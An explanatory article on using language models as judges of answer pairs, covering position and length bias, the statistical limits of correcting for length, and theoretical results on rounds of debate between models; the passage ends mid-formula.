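# Using a language model to judge between two answers: rubrics, length bias and limits on debate rounds

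## How a model picks between two answers

A large language model (LLM) that evaluates answers written by people or other models is acting as a judge, and researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". In the most common arrangement, the judge sees one question and two answers and has to pick the better one. Its verdict may be the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Developers collect thousands of verdicts to rank chatbots, to select the best of several drafts, and to supply the reward when they train new models.

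Much of the appeal of using a model as a judge is its low cost. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid people, mostly graduate students, $20 to judge 20 questions. According to Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, a verdict from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model from 2025, costs about a tenth of a cent.

Other groups were already trying language models as judges in 2023, but Zheng and colleagues studied the method systematically. They reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure excludes ties and is much lower when they are included.

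### One comparison from start to finish

One of the test questions in that study is about business etiquette norms in Japan. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, a smaller model that the researchers had trained, each answered with a bulleted list of seven points, and the two lists overlapped a good deal.

A program pastes the question and both answers into a template, labeling the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". Under the instruction at the top, the judge must be impartial and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. These written criteria are a basic rubric, without weights or score levels. The judge must also ignore the answers' order, length and names, though it is not obvious how a model should reward "level of detail" while ignoring length. The judge must then write a short explanation and end with a fixed code for A, B or a tie, which the program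 can extract.

The model writes its explanation before its verdict so that the reasoning can influence the verdict. A language model generates text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so an explanation written after the verdict could only defend a choice already made.

When GPT-3.5's answer was shown first, GPT-4 wrote that it was more detailed and better organised, cited its advice on dress and language, and chose it. The program then swapped the answers and asked again. This time GPT-4 called Vicuna's answer more detailed, cited its advice on titles and eye contact, and chose that. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own. Because the verdicts conflict, the final result is a tie.

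This second call is the order swap, the standard remedy for position bias, which is a judge's preference for an answer because of where it appears. Researchers disagree on how to merge the results of the two calls. The table compares the rules used by Zheng and colleagues, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) and *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). Each pair in *JudgeBench* contains one correct and one incorrect answer.

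| Verdicts in the two orders | Zheng and colleagues | Pombal and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer wins twice | Win | Win | Win |
| One win, one tie | Tie | Win | Win |
| Two ties | Tie | Tie | Error |
| Each answer wins once | Tie | Tie | Error |

An experimenter with a large sample can also assign the answers' positions at random so that the errors cancel. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) had the judge reread its two explanations when they conflicted and then decide.

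An order swap doubles the number of calls and produces more ties. Soumik ran five judges from 2024 and 2025 on 400 pairs with human votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 12 ties when asked once and 54 after an order swap, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 98 to 131. The human votes contained 97, so whether the extra ties help depends on how many real ties the data contain. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, a test set in which one answer is always better, the swap lowered the accuracy of all five judges, by 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 11.1 points for GPT-4o. Soumik explains that the tie rule discards correct verdicts. It does, but some of those verdicts were correct only because the better answer happened to be in the favoured position, so part of the accuracy lost in the swap was due to luck.

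Swapping the order of the answers also doesn't catch biases that depend on the answer rather than its position. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for the longer answer beyond what its quality warrants. A judge with a strong length bias will pick the longer answer in both orders, so it will look consistent. The same is true of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers from itself or its own model family. Pombal and colleagues count this as bias only when the preference is undeserved, since a strong model's own answers may be better. To measure it, they need pairs for which they already know which answer is worse.

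### Scores and criteria instead of a direct choice

Everything so far has been pairwise comparison: two answers side by side, and a choice. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes it as a function that takes an instruction *i* and two responses and returns one of the two:

f(i, r_m, r_n) = s, where s is m or n

In this scheme, a rubric is just additional text in the judge's input. The formula does not allow ties, although most templates in use do.

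In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a number. Zheng and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 10 and nearly the same list of criteria as in their pairwise template. A program can turn the scores into a pairwise result by comparing them. Pointwise scoring scales better, because 100 models need only 100 scores per question, while comparing every pair takes 4,950 verdicts. But it is coarser, since two answers that both get an 8 are tied even if a judge that saw them together would clearly favour one. On the opening questions of their test, with ties counted, GPT-4's scores matched human votes 60% of the time, and its direct comparisons matched them 66% of the time. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise ranking is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scoring matters where someone needs an absolute mark, as in grading a student's proof.

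In criterion-by-criterion scoring, the judge assesses each requirement separately. Pombal and colleagues give the judge a list of yes-or-no requirements, such as "no commas", and score an answer by the fraction it meets. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) applies the same idea to pairs. The judge assesses both answers on each criterion before the system derives a preference.

Asking a judge to score each criterion does not guarantee that the scores determine its verdict. With the rubric that Soumik tested, the judge scores five criteria from 1 to 5 but states its verdict in a separate field, so the verdict may contradict the scores. Rubrics also introduce another kind of position bias. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges favour score levels at particular places in the list.

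Comparing answers in pairs and scoring them against a rubric can also give different results. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a test in which attorneys recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but their rubric scores barely recovered it. GPT-5.4 also tracked the attorneys' orderings better when it compared pairs. A result about "LLM judges" is therefore specific to the model, template and judging format tested.

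### Rounds of argument

Several models can also judge a pair of answers together. Zeng and colleagues tested one such set-up, ChatEval, in which each model's prompt gives it a different role. The models discuss the two answers, then take turns stating a final preference. Each has its own verdict and may revise it after reading what the others wrote.

In the other set-up, two debaters each defend one of the answers, and a separate judge reads the exchange and decides between them. The experimenter assigns the debaters' positions, so only the judge's verdict can change. Findings about discussion panels, where participants can talk each other into a shared mistake, may therefore not apply to these debates.

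In both set-ups, each participating model produces one response per debate round, with the debate so far as input. A round cap is a fixed maximum number of rounds, after which a set rule determines the verdict, such as a majority vote of the panel or the judge's most recent choice.

A verdict oscillates when it switches back and forth repeatedly between rounds, rather than changing once. Over four rounds, the verdicts "first, second, second, second" contain one change, which may be an improvement. The verdicts "first, second, first, second" oscillate. If the latest verdict is the one that counts, a cap of three rounds then selects the first answer and a cap of four selects the second. The cap ends the switching but gives no reason to trust the final verdict.

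### Two formulas

Leaderboards have to turn many separate verdicts into one ranking, and most of the mathematics for doing so starts from the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a hidden score and makes the chance that one beats another depend only on the difference. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter. Nobody observes a and b directly, so an analyst counts the wins and finds the scores that make those results most probable. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the best estimate of the gap is very close to 1. The formula doesn't account for why A won. Its basic form also doesn't allow ties, so the analyst has to drop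 them, split them or extend the model.

Cohen's kappa answers a different need. Two raters who both toss coins will agree on half of all pairs, so raw agreement flatters them. Kappa removes what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 80% agreement where chance gives 50%, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

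Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. The best result in Soumik came from Gemini 2.5 Flash with a rubric, written reasoning and an order swap. On 400 pairs, it chose A 173 times, B 162 times and a tie 65 times, while the human labels were 158, 145 and 97. Multiplying the model's share for each label by the human share and adding the three products gives a chance agreement of about 36%. The observed agreement was 71%, so kappa is (0.71 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.55. Across all the configurations in the main comparison, agreement ranged from 58% to 71% and kappa from 0.36 to 0.55.

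### Where the labels come from

Checking whether a judge is right requires a label to compare its choice with. Most of the labels in this literature come from three datasets, which measure different things.

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories, including creative writing and mathematics. They collected answers from six models, and 58 people cast about 3,000 votes on those answers. The voters read an instruction much like the one given to GPT-4, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly.

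The famous 80% agreement figure comes from these votes and a larger set by anonymous users of Chatbot Arena, a public website. The researchers measured agreement in two ways. The first includes ties and counts a conflict between the two orders as a tie. By this measure, GPT-4 matched a human voter on 66% of 1,343 comparisons on the opening questions, where random choice among three labels would give 33%. The second measure counts only the comparisons where both the judge and the voter picked a clear winner. Agreement then rises to 85%, against a chance level of 50%, but this covers only 859 comparisons and excludes more than a third of the original set. On the Arena votes, agreement was 87% without ties and 64% with them. If the random baselines are used as chance agreement, kappa for the MT-Bench figures is about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

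With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human voters 85% of the time and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 judges better than people. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three human pairs agrees, while a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters. Zheng and colleagues point this out and offer a fairer ceiling, the agreement between a single voter and the majority, which is 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 was 5 points below this ceiling without ties and 15 points below it with them.

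High agreement with human votes shows that a judge can stand in for the voters, at least on average and for models of that period, but not that the preferred answers were correct. If voters like long or confident answers, a judge that has the same preference will score well. Agreement also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with humans about 70% of the time when the two models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was far stronger, so including many lopsided pairs inflates any judge's score.

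Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar so that the better answer in each pair would not be a matter of taste. In each of its 419 pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other does not, and experts agreed on the label 94% of the time. The researchers cleaned up 100 pairs from existing data and constructed the other 319 to mislead. In the largest group of constructed pairs, a weak model answers the actual instruction, while a stronger source answers a similar but different one, producing a polished answer that misses the actual instruction. The researchers then ran four judges based on ChatGPT on each candidate pair in both orders and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right.

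GPT-4 with a plain prompt scored 93.5% on the ordinary pairs and 73.1% on the constructed ones. A high score on the constructed pairs is good evidence that a judge can look past superficial appeal, but a low score is weak evidence of how often it errs on everyday data, because the filter kept the pairs that fooled one particular 2023 model. This filtering also makes it unsurprising that ChatGPT did worse than chance.

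JudgeBench tests judges on pairs of answers to questions whose correct answer can be checked. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, checked the results automatically, and kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. That yielded 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in programming. Because the same model wrote both answers, differences in style give the judge little help. As a judge, GPT-4o itself scored 51% with a plain prompt. With a longer prompt that had the judge work out its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 57% and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, reached 81% at its highest effort setting.

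Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score of random guessing, but under their swap rule, a judge that chose at random on each call would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. A score near 50% may come from a judge that reliably picks the correct answer on some pairs and is inconsistent on the rest, or from one with consistent preferences unrelated to correctness.

Agreement with these labels shows that a judge can tell a right result from a wrong one. For the models tested, this was close to being able to solve the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. The labels don't measure tone, clarity or usefulness, and an answer can reach the correct result through bad reasoning. A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 44.8% on a second set that Tan and colleagues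 built from its own answers.

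## Why comparisons alone cannot separate quality from length

If a judge favors long answers, those answers win more often and their Bradley-Terry scores rise, whether or not they are better. The obvious fix is to add a length term to the formula, estimate how strongly length affects the judge's choices, and remove that effect from the scores. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends such terms for order, self-preference and verbosity as part of any minimally adequate evaluation.

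Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that this repair cannot work for length when every answer has its own quality score. The verdicts can be exactly the same whether the judge overrates long answers or the long answers really are better.

### The proof, with three answers

The model gives each answer a quality θ and a length x. When the judge sees answer a first and answer b second, the chance that it picks a is

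P(a beats b) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The coefficient c measures how much one unit of extra length shifts the judge's preference toward an answer, and κ measures the effect of being shown first. If both are zero, the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. "Length" can stand for any fixed feature of an answer, such as its word count or its use of bullet points.

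Now pick any number δ. Add δ times its length to the quality of every answer, and subtract δ from c:

(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) + κ = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

Everything involving δ cancels, so the model predicts the same verdict with the same probability for every pair, in either order.

Suppose a judge with no position bias compares answers A, B and C, which are 100, 200 and 400 words long. B beats A 69% of the time, C beats B 60% of the time, and C beats A 77% of the time. The table gives three explanations for these results, with length in hundreds of words.

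| Answer | Length | Quality if c = 0 | Quality if c = 0.5 | Quality if c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| B | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| C | 4 | 2.2 | 0.2 | −1.8 |

C's total lead over B is 0.4 whether c is 0, 0.5 or 1. If c is 0, the whole lead comes from quality. If c is 0.5, C is 0.6 worse in quality, but its extra 200 words are worth 1.0 to the judge. If c is 1, C is 1.6 worse in quality and its extra length is worth 2.0. A lead of 0.4 means a 60% chance of winning, so C's chance is the same in all three cases. The leads in the other two pairs also stay the same. The verdicts therefore fit all three values of c equally well, even though the best answer is C, B or A depending on which value is correct.

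The verdicts do determine the sum θ + cx, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality, up to a constant added to every answer. More comparisons make the estimate of that sum more precise, but they don't help separate its two parts. For a pool of 30 answers, the model has 32 unknowns (30 qualities, c and κ), and the verdicts determine only 30 combinations of them. Two things therefore remain undetermined. One is the added constant, which is harmless because only differences in quality matter. The other is the trade-off between quality and length.

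### Why position bias is different

The effect of position can be measured by comparing the same two answers in both orders. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The quantities inside σ are then 1.39 and 0. The first is A's lead plus κ, and the second is A's lead minus κ, so both the lead and κ are about 0.69. The effect of length can't be measured this way, because A is 100 words long in every comparison.

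For comparisons in general, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes static features, which an item carries into every comparison, from dynamic ones, such as home advantage in sport, which can change between comparisons. An item's score can include the entire effect of any static feature, so an analyst needs an extra constraint to estimate that effect separately.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated a position term for each judge on 65,208 verdicts from four datasets. The term reduced prediction error on held-out questions by 14% to 23%. On MT-Bench, it moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place, where human voters also ranked it.

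They also showed that judging each pair in both orders doesn't fully correct for position bias. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, averaging its verdicts over both orders removes the preference for the first answer. But when the answers are nearly equal in quality, the averaged verdicts respond to a difference between them only about 36% as strongly as the judge's underlying preference does. Position bias can therefore make a judge seem worse at telling answers apart than it is.

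Self-preference can be as hard to isolate as length bias. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two model families each supply one candidate and one judge, and every comparison comes out 50-50. The candidates may be equal and the judges fair. The same result would occur if the first candidate were a full point better, which should give it a 73% chance of winning, but its own family's judge scored it a point too low and the other judge scored its own family's candidate a point too high. A judge from a third family can distinguish these cases because it is related to neither candidate.

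Leaderboards usually give each model one score, and a model's answers vary in length from question to question, so an analyst can estimate a length coefficient. But if a model's longer answers are better, the coefficient will include that advantage as if it were bias. The length-controlled win rates that some leaderboards publish can have the same problem. In the four datasets, adding only a length term reduced prediction error by at most 1%.

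### What a "debiased" score contains

Software that fits the model with a length term will still return a single value of c, because it also uses a prior. A prior states which values are plausible before any data come in. Xu and colleagues use a common kind, which treats values near zero as the most likely for the qualities and for c. Among all the settings that fit the verdicts equally well, the program returns the one that the prior rates highest. Once there are enough verdicts to fix apparent quality, the result is

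c = λN·Cov(φ, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

Here φ is apparent quality, N is the number of answers, λ sets how tightly the prior holds quality near zero, and τ sets how far the prior lets c move from zero. With a loose prior on c, this is almost exactly the slope of a straight line fitted to apparent quality against length. The correction therefore treats any rise in apparent quality with length as bias, which is right only if true quality is unrelated to length.

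In the example above, setting λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1, as for most of the paper's results, gives c = 0.36 and ranks B first. Raising 1/τ² to 10 lowers c to 0.12 and ranks C first, even though the verdicts are the same.

Learning τ from the data doesn't solve this, since each value of τ selects a different split. An earlier ranking model, in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022), explicitly defines an item's "intrinsic" score as the part that the measured features cannot explain. A reader who treats this score as quality is assuming that those features explain none of the quality.

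Xu and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to work on fixed effects going back to 1948. They object that people who correct LLM judges report the coefficient as though they had measured it.

### Showing the same content at two lengths

Having the judge compare a short and a long version of the same content separates length from quality. The two versions have the same quality, so quality cancels, leaving c times the difference in length, plus κ. If the long version wins 73% of the time after allowing for position, its extra length adds one point to the judge's score.

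To test this paired design, Xu and colleagues built answers about the Moon from a bank of 12 true and 12 false statements. Each answer contained six statements, and its quality was the number of true ones minus the number of false ones. The long version added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to each statement. Four open-weight judges, including Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, compared all the versions in both orders. The researchers then analysed the same verdicts twice, first with a separate quality for each version and then with one quality shared by both.

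They used a profile likelihood to measure how strongly the verdicts favor one value of c over another. The analyst fixes c at some value, adjusts all the other unknowns to fit the verdicts as well as possible, and records how probable the verdicts then are. The analyst then repeats this for other values of c and compares the results in nats. One nat is a difference of one in the natural logarithm of that probability, which means that one value of c makes the observed verdicts about 2.7 times as probable as another does.

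When each version had its own quality, the profile was flat to 0.0000 nats in all 48 pools, even though the largest had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. When versions of the same content shared a quality, the evidence grew from 10.8 nats with 8 pieces of content to 30.8 with 15, 75.3 with 25 and 172.7 with 40.

The flat result follows from the algebra and would have appeared with any judge. The paired result is more informative because the evidence about c could have been weak. The log-likelihoods of the best and worst values of c in the range tested differ by 172.7 nats, which means the verdicts are about 10^75 times less probable under the worst value. This figure assumes that the verdicts are independent and the model is correct, so it measures how precisely the data determine c within this model but can't be used to judge whether the model fits the judge's behavior.

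A prior can still pull the paired estimate towards zero. Compared with using no prior, a weak prior on quality changed the estimate by 0.09 on average, and a prior 25 times as strong changed it by 0.66. But this is ordinary shrinkage, and more data reduces it.

The paired design also assumes that the two versions are equally good. That holds here because the added clauses were written to add no content. With ordinary answers, somebody has to write the second version, and a longer explanation may be a better one. If a language model does the rewriting, other things change too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which studied models that score answers for use in training, found that GPT-4o corrected typos when asked to change something unrelated. Its remedy is to rewrite the text a second time to reverse the requested change, then compare the two rewrites, so that both carry the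 same side effects.

### Fifteen judges on one benchmark

Xu and colleagues also tested how much the ordinary, unpaired correction helps when its assumption is true. Each pool contained 30 answers about the Moon, built as before, and exactly five had no false statements. They assigned the empty clauses almost independently of quality, keeping the correlation below 0.12. A judge compared every pair in both orders, which takes 870 verdicts per pool. The score is top-k recall, the share of the five highest-ranked answers that belong to the true best five.

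The researchers queried the commercial judges in July 2026. In the table, a positive κ means that the judge favors the first answer.

| Judge | Pools | Fitted c | Fitted κ | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | +0.35 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | +1.08 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | −1.30 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
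| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | −2.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | −0.84 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | +0.63 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | +1.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | +0.44 | +0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | +1.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | +0.32 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | +0.22 | −0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
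| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | +0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | +1.74 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for the five judges at the top of the table, all cheap models, and made no difference for the strongest judges. The values of c can be compared across judges only because every judge had the same pools and the same prior. The values would change with a different prior, so the table shows which judges favor elaboration more but does not measure any single judge's bias.

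Most of the samples are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 have one pool each. Among the five judges that gained, only Llama (p = 0.010) and Qwen (p = 0.016) have enough pools for a significant result. With three or five pools, the exact test cannot reach p < 0.05, however large the gain is. Treating the five judges as five data points gives an average gain of 0.24 (p = 0.0005). Llama also gained on a second set of pools, about Python and algorithms, where its recall rose from 0.46 to 0.72.

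The correlation between a judge's uncorrected recall and its gain is −0.84, excluding DeepSeek-Coder, which could hardly rank the answers at all. Part of that is a ceiling effect, since the seven judges that already had a recall of 1.00 could not improve. DeepSeek-V4-flash was one of them despite a fitted c of 0.63, so perfect recall here doesn't rule out a length bias that would matter between answers closer in quality.

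The bias in this test is towards elaboration more than word count. In every pair with equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the version that was elaborated or formatted in markdown, but it marked answers down for obvious filler. The size of the bias depends heavily on the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no verbosity bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, including GPT-4o-mini.

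Length residualization, a much simpler method, did as well as the full model. It ranks the answers in the ordinary way, fits a line to their scores against length, and keeps each answer's distance from the line. With all the comparisons available, both methods reached an average recall of 0.85 on the five biased judges, and Xu and colleagues claim no advantage in accuracy for the full model. This is expected from the formula for c, since both methods subtract a straight line in length. Swapping the order of the answers and taking a majority vote left recall unchanged at 0.61.

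### When the correction helps and when it hurts

Outside this benchmark, nobody can make quality and length unrelated. LLMBar comes close in its misleading pairs, where the worse answer is often the longer one. In the largest group of these pairs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, while the expert labels favored it only 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with the labels from 58% to 86%. On the ordinary pairs, the judge and the experts favored the longer answer about equally often, and the correction changed agreement only from 94% to 93%. These results show that the judge's preference for longer answers was misplaced on the misleading pairs. But Xu and colleagues fitted the correction using the expert labels, so it doesn't show that anyone could have found this out from the judge's verdicts alone.

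The same kind of correction lowered recall on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. Recall fell from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles because the humans tended to rate longer summaries higher, so removing the effect of length also removed real differences in quality. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, recall of the best two fell from 0.58 to 0.52. This is weaker evidence of harm, because Nectar's reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which rewards detail. A correction that removed a real bias could lower recall there just because GPT-4 shares that bias.

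In simulations, the benefit of correcting for length shrank steadily as the correlation between true quality and length increased, and correction became harmful once the correlation passed a point that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. This point was higher for a strongly biased judge, which leaves more error to remove, and lower in small pools. Correcting an unbiased judge lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79. These results don't provide a universal threshold, and an analyst who has only the verdicts doesn't know the correlation.

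### Checking against a few trusted labels

For users who cannot produce paired versions, Xu and colleagues propose a check they call a trusted-anchor gate. The user gets reliable verdicts on a few pairs, from people or a stronger judge, and turns the correction on only if the corrected ranking agrees with those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one does. This tests whether the correction helps on this kind of task, but does not measure c.

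The researchers tested the check on 60 pools with five judges. They drew the trusted pairs 100 times per pool, which gave 6,000 decisions at each number of labels. The check wrongly turned the correction on twice with five labels and never with ten or more. But the 6,000 decisions come from only 60 independent pools, so the results are still compatible with errors in up to 6% of pools.

Because the check is cautious, it often leaves a useful correction off. In pools where the correction would help, the check turned it on 22% of the time with five labels, 59% with 40 and 51% with 60. With 40 labels, recall in those pools was 0.76, compared with 0.85 if the correction had always been on.

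Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times the $0.014 cost of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on a pool. If one decision serves 100 similar pools, the labels add about a seventh of a cent to each, provided that length and quality are related in the same way in all of them. With the cost spread this way, Xu and colleagues put the checked GPT-4o-mini at a recall of 0.89 for an eighteenth of the price of GPT-5.1, which reaches 0.93. This comparison favors GPT-4o-mini because it assumes that the correction is on and uses the number of comparisons at which the model does best, about 200. With all 870, its corrected recall was 0.76.

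## What theory says about adding rounds of argument

The theoretical case for more rounds starts with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. In its version of debate, two debaters, Alice and Bob, choose their own answers and then take turns making statements up to a limit. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

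To work out how much this helps a judge, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power. The questions the judge can settle then depend on the number of steps. A step is one statement by one debater, so a debate round has two steps.

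| Steps | When the answer is yes | Complexity class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The judge accepts the question unaided | P |
| 1 | Alice has a statement that convinces the judge | NP |
| 2 | Alice has a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number n | Alice can win an exchange of n statements | ΣₙP |
| Polynomial in the question's length | Alice can win the whole exchange | PSPACE |

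PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer if the debaters play optimally in a debate of polynomially many steps. Playing optimally means always making the statement that does best against the best possible replies. Computer scientists believe that each class in the table is larger than the one above it, but nobody has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P.

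One of the paper's examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^30, or about a billion. She must give a count for each half of the range, and Bob names a half whose count is wrong. She then splits that half, and so on. After 30 challenges only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Before that, the judge only has to add and subtract. With a cap of 10 challenges, the disputed range would still contain about a million numbers, and the judge would have to count its primes unaided.

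A judge's verdict can also change repeatedly in a debate that is going well. In another example, Alice suggests Alaska for a vacation and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who decided after each of the last three statements would choose Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again. The verdict oscillates because each statement adds a relevant new fact. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

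They call these results "analogies only". The theorem assumes that the judge applies its algorithm without error and that the algorithm was chosen to suit the problem. Neither is guaranteed when the judge is a language model with a length bias. The debaters also have to find the best statements, and the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie is an empirical claim.

Extra rounds help only if the judge uses them. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied how many bits of the question and transcript a judge must read to decide correctly. For problems that debate can settle efficiently, this number needs to grow only logarithmically with the question's length. In their method, cross-examination, one debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a step they say is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a computation with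 about a million steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits, 20 to find the step and 3 to check it.

That debate needs only two speeches, but one of them is enormous, so the number of rounds means little unless we also know how long the messages are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that deleting a round the judge never reads does no harm, because an honest debater can imagine a reply from the opponent and continue from there.

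### How two judges can swap verdicts forever

When the judges on a panel revise their verdicts, those verdicts can oscillate too. The DeGroot model, a standard model of how opinions spread, treats each revision as a weighted average. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested it on language models. Suppose two judges have scores x and y between 0 and 1, where a score above 0.5 favors the first answer. Each judge gives weight w to its own view and 1 − w to the other's. If both revise at once, their new scores are

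x′ = wx + (1 − w)y

y′ = wy + (1 − w)x

Subtracting the second line from the first gives x′ − y′ = (2w − 1)(x − y). So each round multiplies the difference between x and y by 2w − 1 and leaves their average unchanged. The table shows this for two judges who start at 0.90 and 0.10.

| Round | w = 0 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.34, 0.66 | 0.66, 0.34 |
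| 2 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.56, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.53, 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.51, 0.49 |

At w = 0, each judge adopts the other's view, so they swap positions forever. At w = 0.3, each round multiplies the difference between their scores by −0.4, so the scores converge but both verdicts flip every round. At w = 0.7, the scores converge just as fast and no verdict changes. In this model, two judges can overshoot each other only if each gives the other's view more weight than its own.

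The flipping at w = 0.3 continues forever only because the scores average exactly 0.5. If the judges start at 0.90 and 0.30, their scores are 0.48 and 0.72 after one round and 0.65 and 0.55 after two. From then on, both favor the first answer. So unless the judges defer completely, verdicts in this model flip forever only when the panel is evenly split on average. A tie describes that panel's position better than its verdict at the round limit.

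A panel's majority can also stay the same while its members' verdicts change. Pokharel and Dantu arranged three agents in a ring, so that each read only one neighbor. If each agent copied that neighbor's verdict every round, the verdicts would move around the ring. Starting with two verdicts for the first answer and one for the second, every agent would keep changing its verdict, but the vote would stay two to one for the first answer.

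If the judges take turns revising, they no longer swap views. With full deference, the first judge to revise adopts the other's view, and the second then has nothing to change. More generally, each revision multiplies the difference between their scores by w, which is never negative, so neither judge overshoots. But taking turns introduces a new order effect, in which the judge who revises last has more influence on the result. With w = 0.3 and starting scores of 0.90 and 0.10, both judges end near 0.28 if the judge who started at 0.90 revises first, and near 0.72 if the other does.

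### Judges that hold on to an opinion

The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a permanent pull towards each judge's first opinion, x(0):

x′ = λ[wx + (1 − w)y] + (1 − λ)x(0)

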